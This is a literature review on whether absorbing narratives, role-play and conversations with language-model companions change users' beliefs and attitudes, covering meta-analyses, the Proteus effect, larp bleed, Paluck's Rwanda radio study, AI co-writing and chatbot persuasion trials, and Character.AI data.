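Video game designers usually control the message too. Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023) combined studies of story-based games and found that playing them shifted attitudes towards the game's subject by 0.24 standard deviations when researchers asked players directly. Implicit measures, which infer attitudes from signs such as how quickly people pair words, showed a shift of 0.36, but this figure comes from far fewer results (18 compared with 101). Longer play produced larger changes in implicit attitudes. Kolek and colleagues judged half of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

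Acting in a story doesn't seem to change attitudes much more than watching one. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of radio, television and film experiments, found an average shift in attitudes of 0.28 standard deviations, about the same as for games. The comparison is rough because the games and films covered different subjects. It also covers only attitudes, and a player may feel warmer towards refugees after a game about them without changing any belief about how many there are or why they fled.

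### Taking on the traits of an avatar

In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave people virtual bodies of different heights and had them interact with someone who secretly worked for the experimenters. People with taller virtual bodies behaved more confidently, even when they later met the person face to face. Yee and Bailenson called this the Proteus effect, after the shape-changing Greek god. People take on traits they associate with their avatar, the figure that represents them on screen.

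*Avatar characteristics induce users' behavioral conformity with small-to-medium effect sizes* (Ratan, Beyea and colleagues, 2019) combined 46 experiments involving 3,867 people. It found an average correlation of .24 between the avatar's traits and the user's behaviour or attitudes, equivalent to a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish only their successes. Correcting for this lowered the correlation to .18, or about 0.37 standard deviations.

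This evidence is stronger in one respect than most research on absorption. The experimenters assigned avatars at random, so people who were already confident could not pick the tall ones.

The usual explanation is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, as an outsider would. A user whose mapmaker character has just stood up to an armed ferryman may conclude that she is braver than she thought. A simpler explanation is that the avatar brings certain ideas to mind. In one experiment, people with avatars dressed in black showed more aggression than people with avatars in white, possibly because black clothes made them think of villains.

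The self-perception explanation has some support, since people who controlled an avatar changed more than people who only watched one. In another study, the avatar's gender had more influence on people in a later maths task if they had customised the avatar themselves. Role-play users often both control and customise their characters. Even so, Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine (2024) note in *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* that very few studies have examined why the effect happens.

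It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because only five of the 46 experiments measured behaviour after people had stopped using the avatar. Most of the experiments also gave people a body to look at, whereas a text-chat user has only a description of the mapmaker.

The Proteus effect mainly concerns how people act and see themselves. People who took on a virtual body resembling Albert Einstein's did better on a puzzle, but they presumably gained no new knowledge. In Orrowmere, the effect would be more likely to make the user feel daring or suspicious than to convince her that betrayed people betray others. But if she plays a suspicious mapmaker for months and comes to see herself as a suspicious person, she may start to trust people less, whatever Maren says.

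### Arguing a position in role

In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students give a talk in favour of an assigned position while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position than the listeners did. The speakers seemed to have improvised more on those two topics. In their follow-up experiment two years later, students who had to improvise changed their opinions more than students who only read a script aloud.

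In 1965, Janis and Leon Mann asked young women who smoked to play a patient who had just learned from her doctor that she had lung cancer. These women later cut down on cigarettes more than women who had heard a recording of such a scene. Both groups received much the same information, so acting in the scene apparently had an added effect, which may have come from absorption, fear, or the effort of finding words for the patient.

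Improvising could change minds because people look for reasons that they themselves find convincing, and they are less likely to object to an argument they have just thought of than to someone else's. Another explanation, from self-perception theory, is that speakers hear themselves defending a position and conclude that they must partly believe it.

On either account, what the user writes could affect her more than what the model generates. Suppose the mapmaker has to convince a village council that the ferryman will betray them. The user now needs reasons why betrayed people can't be trusted, and may remember a colleague who behaved that way. If she has the mapmaker defend the ferryman instead, she will look for opposing reasons and may end up less convinced of Maren's claim than before. The effect may be weaker when the model suggests the arguments, because the user thinks of fewer of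 them herself.

The students in the early experiments knew they were arguing about the real world, while in the companion chat the council in Orrowmere is deciding about one invented ferryman. The user may never turn her case against him into a claim about people in general.

### Bleed in live role-play

Live-action role-players, or larpers, dress up as their characters and act them out in person, often for a whole weekend. They use the word "bleed" for anything that carries over between player and character. They call it bleed-in when a player's bad mood makes her character irritable, and bleed-out when her character's grief stays with her after the game. Hugaas's *Bleed and Identity* includes values and opinions in the definition, so a belief that a player picked up in a larp and kept afterward would count.

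*Can two worlds bleed* (University of Sydney, 2022) summarises research on larpers and reports that most participants experienced bleed. Some found it hard to return to everyday life, and the consequences were sometimes life-altering.

This is weak evidence about belief. Most of it comes from observation, interviews and players' self-reports, without a comparison group. Bowman and Lukka, for instance, analysed their own experiences of a larp. Hugaas proposes a conceptual model, and *Bleed-out on the Brain*, by Leonard and Thurman, uses neuroscience findings, such as research on hormones linked to trust, to explain why players bond. People who choose to spend a weekend as someone else may also want the experience to change them. Because their community uses the term "bleed", they are probably quicker to notice and report the effect.

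In the study closest to companion chats, *Bleed in Dungeons & Dragons*, Scholte Albers and de Wit asked players to create a character with a personality like their own, a personality unlike their own, or traits they wished they had. The players then used these characters for several months in an online version of the game, where people can also act out scenes by typing to each other.

Players whose characters resembled them put more of themselves into the character than they took from it. Characters unlike the player produced more bleed-out than similar ones. This could be compatible with research on the Proteus effect, despite the apparent conflict. In that research, feeling close to an avatar seems to strengthen its influence, but a player has nothing new to take from a character identical to her, however close she feels to it. The study was exploratory and used new measures of bleed, so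 its findings are better treated as ideas to test.

If they hold up, a user who plays herself in Orrowmere may be less open to influence from her own character than a user who plays a ruthless smuggler, though Maren could still influence her. Larps also have a clear ending, when players change clothes and go home. A companion chat doesn't, so the user can return to Maren even while waiting for a bus.

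### A character who speaks to the user and answers

People often respond to fictional characters much as they do to real people. Green and Appel describe parasocial interaction, in which viewers feel as if they are in a conversation with someone on screen. They also cite research suggesting that people automatically treat computers as social partners. Maren should produce the feeling of conversation more easily than a television presenter, because she replies.

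But knowing that a computer controls a character seems to reduce its influence. Ratan and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues in which a character influenced people more if they thought a human controlled it. By that logic, Maren would have more influence if the user believed a person was typing her lines. Computer-controlled characters could barely hold a conversation then, however, so the difference may be smaller with a modern language model.

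Speaking to the user directly also brings her own life into the story. Green and Appel report that memories that fit a story tend to reinforce its message, while experience that contradicts it can make people critical and break their absorption. If Maren says "you know what betrayal does to people", a user whose ex-husband was betrayed and then cheated on her can easily think of him as an example, while one who has forgiven an unfaithful partner and never cheated herself can object from her own experience.

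### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

The best-known test of a long serial took place in Rwanda in 2004 and 2005, ten years after the genocide. The serial was *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), a radio soap opera about two neighbouring communities whose conflict resembles that between Hutus and Tutsis. A boy and girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a peace movement. Other characters explain how violence develops and how people recover from trauma.

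In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck randomly assigned 12 communities, with 40 adults in each, to hear this serial or one about health. Research assistants visited every month for a year and played four 20-minute episodes for each group. People cried out when someone beat a character and called encouragement to the girl when her romance ran into trouble. The two serials held their audiences' interest about equally well.

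The serial did not change personal beliefs in the way its makers intended. Both groups gave similar answers on whether violence builds gradually and whether bystanders share responsibility for it. People who had heard *New Dawn* were slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover, although the serial taught that they can. In group discussions, they were also more likely to blame violence on "evil people", contrary to the serial's message.

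*New Dawn* did change perceived social norms, Paluck's term for people's sense of how others behave or ought to behave. Listeners became more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree and that it isn't naive to trust. After a year of listening, someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of telling her children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance. Listeners also reported slightly more empathy for prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders.

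Behaviour changed too. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and secretly took notes on how people decided to share it. In most health groups, someone suggested giving it to the local authority and everyone agreed. People voiced only one dissenting opinion across the six health groups, compared with seven across the six *New Dawn* groups.

Beliefs may not have changed because the listeners knew the subject too well. Nearly all had been in Rwanda when the genocide began. The serial taught that violence builds up slowly, but one participant remembered that it "fell upon us like a sudden rain". Most users know much less about Orrowmere's topics than Rwandans knew about violence, so Maren's claims might meet less resistance.

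The distinction between beliefs and norms is also not always clear. Paluck classed "it is naive to trust" as a norm, but disagreeing with it arguably expresses a personal opinion. In a companion chat study, participants' answers about whether most people can be trusted might change differently from their answers about what causes betrayal.

Listening in groups may also have mattered. Paluck points out that people who listen together see how their neighbours react, which can change their idea of what is normal. A user alone with Maren can't see how others react, although Maren can tell her what "everyone" in Orrowmere thinks.

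Paluck's experiment compared two absorbing serials with different messages, so it shows the effect of a year of one message, not the added effect of absorption. Its results also differ from those of the wider research, in which Rahmani and colleagues found a clear effect on beliefs (0.32 standard deviations) but no significant effect on norms (0.06). Only eight of their studies measured norms, so the effect on norms remains uncertain.

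Rahmani and colleagues also found larger average effects in laboratories (0.32) than in the field (0.11), where people watch or listen in more ordinary conditions. The field estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. Companion chats take place at home, but a user who writes every other message probably pays more attention than someone listening to the radio while cooking dinner.

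### Heavy television viewing

Cultivation research deals with much longer exposure than the roughly 16 hours of drama that Paluck's listeners heard. It grew out of work by the communication scholar George Gerbner, who argued that heavy television viewers come to see the real world as more like the one on screen. For example, they may overestimate how many people work in law enforcement or their own chance of becoming victims of crime.

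Across 406 samples from the 1970s onward, the average correlation between viewing and such beliefs or attitudes is about .11. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) reports a similar correlation of .12, which was higher for specific types of content and lower in studies of active use. The lower correlation for active use may be relevant to role-play, though posting a photo is not much like acting out a story.

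These correlations may overstate television's influence, because people who fear crime may stay home and watch more television. They may also understate it, because people who seldom watch still talk to people who do, so the studies compare heavy and light exposure to the same culture. Television viewers also get many conflicting messages, while a companion user hears mostly from one character. And because cultivation studies count hours of viewing, they can't distinguish absorbed viewers from people who leave the set on for company.

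### How small shifts could add up

Even a tiny effect could matter for a user who returns every evening, but only if enough of it lasts until the next session. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose each session shifts a belief by 0.05 standard deviations, and half of the total shift remains by the next session. After the first session the total is 0.05. By the second session it has faded to 0.025, and that session raises it to 0.075. The third raises it to 0.0875. The total levels off at 0.10, because then the 0.05 that fades between sessions equals the 0.05 that each session adds.

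If nine-tenths of the effect survives until the next session, the total grows toward 0.50. The limit is the effect of one session divided by the share that fades before the next one, which gives 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.50 in this case and 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 when half fades.

| Total shift right after session | Half survives | Nine-tenths survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
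| 20 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Persistence therefore matters more here than the effect of one session. If a more gripping story doubled the session effect but still only half of that effect survived, the limit would be 0.20. The less gripping story would reach 0.50 if nine-tenths of its effect survived.

How much of the shift survives also depends on how often the user plays. Suppose 10% of the remaining shift fades each day. A user who plays every evening keeps 90% between sessions and approaches a shift of 0.50. A user who plays once a week keeps 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and levels off just below 0.10. The nightly user ends up with about five times the shift, even though both users forget at the same rate and respond equally to each session.

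The calculation assumes that every session shifts the same belief in the same direction, and that the twentieth repetition has as much effect as the first. Real sessions are unlikely to be this regular. Maren might not mention betrayal again for weeks, and the user's friends may argue the opposite in the meantime.

Evidence on persistence is mixed. Rahmani and colleagues found average effects of 0.27 standard deviations immediately after a programme and 0.20 after a delay. The difference was not significant, but the two averages came from different studies. Almost all studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found a decline, which is the opposite of a sleeper effect. We can't tell from these declines how much of an effect would remain after one night, which is the figure required in the calculation for someone who talks to Maren every evening.

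## Randomized experiments with language models

In most of the experiments described so far, people were given a story that someone else had written. Language models let researchers also test stories that people write about their own lives, and conversations that contain no story. Co-writing with a model can change attitudes a lot on some subjects, but plain argument can too. Trials lasting several weeks are closer to companion chats, but they have focused mostly on loneliness and attachment.

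### Co-writing with the As-If Machine

The As-If Machine, which Ashkinaze and colleagues presented in October 2026, helps people write about how a public problem would affect their own lives. It starts with a form. In the first experiment, people chose a health concern and described things such as a typical Friday afternoon. Four "agents", each a language model with its own instructions, then use the answers:

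- The Initializer writes an opening scene. The person phones a specialist and learns that the first free appointment is in 14 months, because the hospital has lost a federal training grant.
- The Predictor works out what the delay would do to this particular person.
- The Storyteller combines the opening and the consequences into a plot, which the person doesn't see.
- The Autocompleter suggests the next few words whenever the person pauses while continuing the scene. She can accept a suggestion with the Tab key or keep typing.

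In the first experiment, on science funding, 1,007 participants had six minutes to write. In the second, 894 participants had seven minutes, and the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life.

Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group used a language model to write about the problem. The second read a vignette, a short ready-made story on the same issue. The science funding vignette was about a girl whose cancer a new therapy cured, and the satellite vignette was a scenario from a NATO workshop. The third group used the language model to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours.

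The table shows how far the first group differed from each of the others, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness, against the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Psychological closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, against the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

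An effect of 0.54 is large for this field. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the personal importance of satellite cybersecurity at 83 after writing about an attack, 72 after reading the vignette and 69 after unrelated writing.

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more in the second. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding, the topic of the first experiment. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the second topic, and political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes towards it. The questions may also have mattered, because one of the two about attitudes to science was how much people had benefited from American science over the past decade. A story about a future waiting list gives them little reason to change their answer.

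People who knew little about the subject usually changed more. Among those who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, co-writing shifted attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations more than the vignette. Among everyone else, the difference was zero. For satellites, the figures were 0.68 and 0.47, a gap that could be due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that people reject false statements more readily when they know enough to check them. It also suggests that a role-play about betrayal would have more influence on a user who has never thought much about the subject than on someone who knows it well, such as a divorce lawyer.

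Information may have changed attitudes as much as the story did. Many people hadn't realised how much they depend on satellites, and one wrote that "a lot of what I use works on these systems". A leaflet explaining that card payments can fail without satellites might have changed their attitudes too. Neither comparison group received the same facts in plain form, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the facts from the effects of the story, the personal details or the act of writing.

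Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured attitudes only once, immediately after the task, and did not test factual beliefs.

### Letting writers supply the feelings

After testers objected to having feelings written for them, Ashkinaze and colleagues barred the model from doing so in both experiments. People then supplied the emotion themselves. Their own text contained more words such as "feel", "worried" and "panic" than the model suggestions they accepted, which contributed words such as "street" and "kitchen".

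The machine could therefore change attitudes without telling people how they felt. Companion characters often have no rule against this. Instead of describing an action, such as "Maren keeps hold of your hand", a character might say "you realise that you have never trusted anyone so much", which tells the user what she feels and perhaps what she believes about herself. She may reject it, as the testers did, or go along with it because it suits the scene. Because the rule applied for everyone who used the machine, the experiments don't show which response is more likely or whether the rule made the stories more persuasive.

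### Did closeness or transportation change attitudes?

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured transportation with four questions adapted from the short form of the Transportation Scale. They then combined both experiments and estimated how much of the machine's advantage over the vignette was mediated by closeness, transportation or both.

The model uses five numbers, all in standard deviations. Co-writing raised closeness by 0.37. Each standard deviation of closeness went with 0.61 more transportation. With closeness held constant, co-writing added only 0.01 to transportation. Attitudes were 0.42 more favourable for each standard deviation of closeness and 0.21 more favourable for each standard deviation of transportation. Multiplying the numbers along each route from co-writing to attitudes gives the estimated size of the effect through that route.

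| Route from co-writing to attitudes | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through closeness alone | 0.37 × 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Through closeness, then transportation | 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Through transportation alone | 0.01 × 0.21 | 0.00 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues give 0.15 for the first route, presumably because they used unrounded numbers. Together the routes account for 59% of the machine's effect on attitudes.

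Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the machine around advice from transportation research, such as using vivid detail and a clear chain of cause and effect. If absorption mattered most, the routes through transportation should have been the largest. Instead, most of the explained effect was linked to people seeing what the problem had to do with their own lives, which is evidence against transportation as the main route. A user might likewise take Maren's remark about betrayal more seriously because it reminds her of her sister, even if the ferry crossing bores her.

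But like other mediation estimates, this one can't establish that closeness changed attitudes, because Ashkinaze and colleagues randomized only what people wrote or read, not closeness or absorption. Someone who already cared about science might both find the subject relevant and want more funding for it. In the science experiment, a hidden influence of this kind would cancel the estimated effect of closeness if it produced a correlation of about .40 between the parts of closeness and attitudes that the model left unexplained. Such an influence would be fairly strong but not implausible.

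Another reason for doubt is that, compared with unrelated writing, co-writing about science funding raised closeness by 0.80 standard deviations but attitudes by only 0.10. The mediation analysis fits these figures only if co-writing improved attitudes by 0.33 through closeness and worsened them by 0.23 in some other way. That may have happened, since some people said they had thought about their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. A simpler explanation is that closeness affects attitudes less than the correlation suggests.

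The model also assumes that closeness came before transportation, although people reported both at the same time. Using figures that Ashkinaze and colleagues report, we can work out roughly what happens if the order is reversed. Co-writing raised transportation by 0.23 in total. Adjusting for transportation reduces its effect on closeness from 0.37 to 0.26, so 0.11 of that effect would run through transportation. The three routes then become:

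- transportation alone: 0.23 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05
- transportation, then closeness: 0.11 × 0.42 ≈ 0.05
- closeness alone: 0.26 × 0.42 ≈ 0.11

Closeness alone is still the largest route, but the share of the explained effect that involves transportation grows from about a quarter to nearly half. Ashkinaze and colleagues defend their order by pointing out that adjusting for closeness removes almost all of the machine's effect on transportation, while adjusting for transportation leaves most of the machine's effect on closeness. This shows that transportation can't be the only source of closeness, but it doesn't establish which came first.

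It is also unclear how much transportation and closeness differ. One transportation question was whether people could picture themselves in the scene, and one closeness question was whether they could clearly imagine funding cuts affecting them personally. Someone who vividly imagined herself on hold with the hospital would probably say yes to both. Green and Appel describe a proposal by Bilandzic that personal experience and transportation are two forms of closeness, which may strengthen each other. If that is right, dividing the effect between the two may not be very meaningful.

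The comparison between the two experiments supports transportation slightly more. Relative to the vignette, the machine raised transportation by 0.38 standard deviations for satellites, but by only 0.10 for science funding, which was not significant. The effect on attitudes was also larger for satellites, while the effect on closeness hardly differed. Part of the gap in attitude effects may arise because the science vignette, about a girl with cancer, moved its readers more than the satellite vignette, a NATO scenario. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimate that this explains about a fifth of the gap, using the link between emotion and attitudes from the science experiment. Using the stronger link from the satellite experiment would raise the share to over a third. The difference between the vignettes does not explain the gap when the machine is compared with unrelated writing, and that gap was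 even larger.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote the story

If absorption changes beliefs, making the same text less absorbing should make it less persuasive. Telling readers that a machine wrote it may reduce their absorption.

Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, gave 325 people in Germany one of two very short stories about a couple. Humans had written both stories, but the researchers told half the participants that the author was an AI and the other half that it was someone called Mika J. Baker. Transportation averaged 4.35 out of 7 for stories attributed to the AI and 4.91 for those attributed to Baker, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

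In a second experiment with 489 Americans, the difference was again 0.45 for stories about everyday life, but only 0.17 and not significant for science fiction. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers doubt whether a machine without feelings can write about a family dinner, but expect it to know something about robots. If so, thinking about the machine behind Maren might spoil a scene about divorce more than a scene about dragons.

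The size of these effects is uncertain. In the first experiment, Messingschlager and Appel excluded 71 people who couldn't recall the supposed author, so the result applies to readers who paid attention to the label. The introduction to the AI was also longer than the one to Baker. And both experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT, when a story by an AI was still a novelty.

Later results are mixed. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on 16 experiments with 27,491 people, and the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* also describes a bias against AI writing that is hard to reduce. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of labels on enjoyment among 254 people who read stories of about 200 words. In Abel's experiment with 654 people, the AI label lowered ratings of a story,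 but people spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay just as much to finish it. Some readers may therefore give AI-labeled stories lower ratings without being less interested in them, and this bias could also lower their scores on the Transportation Scale.

Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu measured beliefs, which Messingschlager and Appel did not. In their three experiments, which Hamilton summarises, an AI label lowered transportation, increased counterarguing and weakened story-consistent beliefs. According to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu and Liu also swapped the labels on human and ChatGPT stories, so they could separate the effect of the label from that of the writing. Transportation theory predicts these results, but the label could also have made people trust the stories' claims less, regardless of how absorbed they were.

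Research on plain messages makes general distrust of AI a slightly less likely explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Almost everyone believed the label they saw, but it made no significant difference to how much their attitudes changed. If AI labels weaken stories but not arguments, the reason could be that they make readers less absorbed in the story. But people may also trust an expert AI on policy and doubt that an AI knows anything about experiences such as grief.

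AI-written stories can also be less absorbing when readers aren't told who wrote them. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 380 people a story by either a student or ChatGPT without naming the author. The students' stories transported readers slightly more, by 0.21 standard deviations. They also used far more personal pronouns, which statistically explained most of the difference. Words such as "I" and "me" made up 2.8% of the students' text and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's stories came from a 2023 model. This weakness is unlikely to affect companion chats, where characters say "I" and "you" all the time.

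### Persuasion without a story

A chatbot can change people's minds in a few minutes of ordinary conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the person talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot argued against the person's rating. It argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5, a stricter one if it was below 5, and either at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs.

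| Chatbot's aim | Rating before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral chats. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant. The results are therefore evidence of a lasting effect, not a sleeper effect.

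One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued in the direction ratings would have drifted anyway. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, and those who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one. The neutral condition averaged high and low ratings together, so drifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random every time would have avoided the problem.

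Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found the arguing chatbot no more convincing and no less likeable than the neutral one. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it.

The experiment had no story for participants to become absorbed in, but their opinions still differed from their original ratings two weeks later. So if a role-play changed a user's views for two weeks, that alone would not show that the story caused the change.

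Much larger studies have found that chatbots can persuade with facts and arguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that a model could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories they had been unsure about. The model was much less effective at this when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

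Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. They instructed the models to use different strategies, including storytelling, and the most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so people seem to have responded to the amount of apparent information even when some of it was wrong.

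A rough comparison suggests that argument can change attitudes about as much as co-writing. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which used facts, raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100. Writing about a satellite attack raised scores on the attitude questions by 9 to 14 points compared with unrelated writing. The topics, questions and participants were different, so the two methods may not be equally persuasive. Still, a large change in attitude after a chat is no reason to assume that a story caused it.

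Hackenburg and colleagues' storytelling instruction comes closest to comparing a claim made in a scene with the same claim made in plain conversation. But a model telling an anecdote to win a political argument is quite different from a model playing Maren.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Researchers have also randomly assigned people to use chatbots for weeks, usually to find out whether this makes them less lonely. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.

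*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) included a group whose members discussed a new personal topic every day, much as they might with a companion. The main outcomes were loneliness, isolation from other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews further trials with similar aims. In one, a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing over six weeks. In another, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person.

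None of the multi-week trials described here had both transportation and belief among its main outcomes. One did measure belief that an AI is conscious, as Maren claims to be.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations, to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had their own experiences. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or British politics) and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

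After four weeks, people who talked to a warm version of the model scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 than people who talked to a cold one on questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. The difference was 11 points on whether AI *seems* conscious. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious. The questions were about AI in general, so the effect extended beyond people's views of the model they had talked to.

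The comparison was between warm and cold versions, so part of the difference may come from the cold versions making people more sceptical. The warm versions also expressed emotions and claimed experiences that only a conscious being could have. Some people may have believed them, much as they might believe a chatbot about the side effects of a drug. That would not require an absorbing story, and the participants were discussing their lives or politics rather than acting out a plot.

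Attachment doesn't explain the result very well either. People felt sadder about parting from the warm versions overall, but attachment was strongest for a moderately warm version and weaker for the warmest, while belief in AI consciousness tended to keep rising with warmth. Over the month, the gap in how engaging people found the warm and cold versions shrank from 11 points at the first session to 4 at the twentieth, as some of their enthusiasm faded. People were rating the model, not their absorption in a story, but this suggests that a belief can change even as the conversations become less exciting.

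Kirk and colleagues also gave a separate group of 1,506 people only one conversation. A month later, talking to a warm version of the model had made no significant difference to their belief in AI consciousness (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated conversations. But the people who talked to the model for four weeks answered at the end of that period, while the single-conversation group had not used it for a month. A single conversation may have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it. Asking some of that group on the evening of their conversation would show whether there was an early effect.

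## Surveys, chat logs and clinical cases of chatbot users

The people in those trials talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. Real companion users pick their own character, help write the plot and stop when they like, so surveys and chat logs resemble the evenings in Orrowmere more closely than the trials do. This evidence is also harder to interpret, because nobody assigned these users to a story at random. If someone's beliefs changed, the cause may have been flattery, attachment to the character or an existing illness rather than the story. Researchers also hear mostly from unusual users, such as enthusiasts and people who came to harm.

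### Absorption in a story-based app

Betwixt is a mental health app in which users wander through a fantasy world called the In-Between. A mentor known as "the Voice" asks about their fears and hopes, and they answer by pressing buttons or typing. The story has 11 levels of about half an hour each. In the summer of 2024, Tschopp and Klein surveyed 348 adults who had reached at least the third level (*Immerse & befriend*, 2026). They asked how absorbed people were in the story, how much the Voice seemed like a friend, and how much they enjoyed the app.

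The table shows how much each outcome differed, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of transportation or of seeing the Voice as a friend, with the other held constant.

| Outcome | Transportation | Seeing the Voice as a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Intention to keep using the app | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Stress over the past month | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

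Adjusting for age, gender, education and other views of the relationship barely changed the figures for transportation.

Tschopp and Klein did not ask about beliefs, so their survey can't show whether absorbed users came to agree with anything in the story. The Voice also follows a script, so it can't drift towards the user's opinions over several months, as a language model can. Tschopp and Klein warn that their results may not apply to chatbots that adapt to the user.

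The survey is still useful for separating absorption from attachment. The two were moderately correlated (.38), but each was associated with enjoyment when the other was held constant. A study of companion chats that measured only attachment would therefore miss absorption's separate link to enjoyment. Absorption may also affect belief indirectly, because people who plan to come back will hear more of the character's claims. But these are correlations from a single questionnaire, and people may have become absorbed because they were enjoying themselves. Those who found the In-Between dull had probably deleted the app before the survey began, which would help explain the high average transportation score (6.13 out of 7).

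Tschopp and Klein's transportation score covers less than its name suggests. They gave people 11 items from Green and Brock's scale, but the answers didn't fit together well for an unfolding story, so they kept only three, on picturing the events, picturing oneself in the scene and being mentally involved. The eight they dropped include the items on being emotionally affected and on wanting to know how the story ends.

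### What people do on Character.AI

Research on Character.AI describes the stories people play, but not how absorbed they are or what they believe afterwards. Julia Kieserman, Rosanna Bellini and their colleagues at New York University collected data on more than 5.7 million Character.AI chatbots and examined a sample of nearly 1,500 popular ones. According to NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, creators designed about 63% of the sample for romantic or intimate role-play. About 39% came from existing fandoms, such as anime or video games, and 22% mentioned violence, though a chatbot could belong to several categories. Roughly a quarter involved an imbalance of power, typically with the chatbot as a mafia boss or chief executive and the user as a subordinate.

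Kieserman compares these chatbots to fan fiction more than to a replacement for company, which makes it reasonable to look for transportation on the platform. The comparison also suggests which context-free claims users encounter there. A mafia boss who is jealous because he loves the user implies that jealousy can come from love outside the story too, and a user may encounter the same idea in dozens of popular characters. She may still not believe it, since romance readers have encountered that hero for generations and many would leave a real man who behaved like him.

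These percentages describe characters rather than conversations. The same is true of the data in *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), which cover 1.2 million users and more than three million character pages. A page contains the character's greeting and a definition of up to 32,000 characters of text, but not users' conversations with it. Those conversations may differ from the character's intended purpose, for example if people mostly use a romance character for help with homework.

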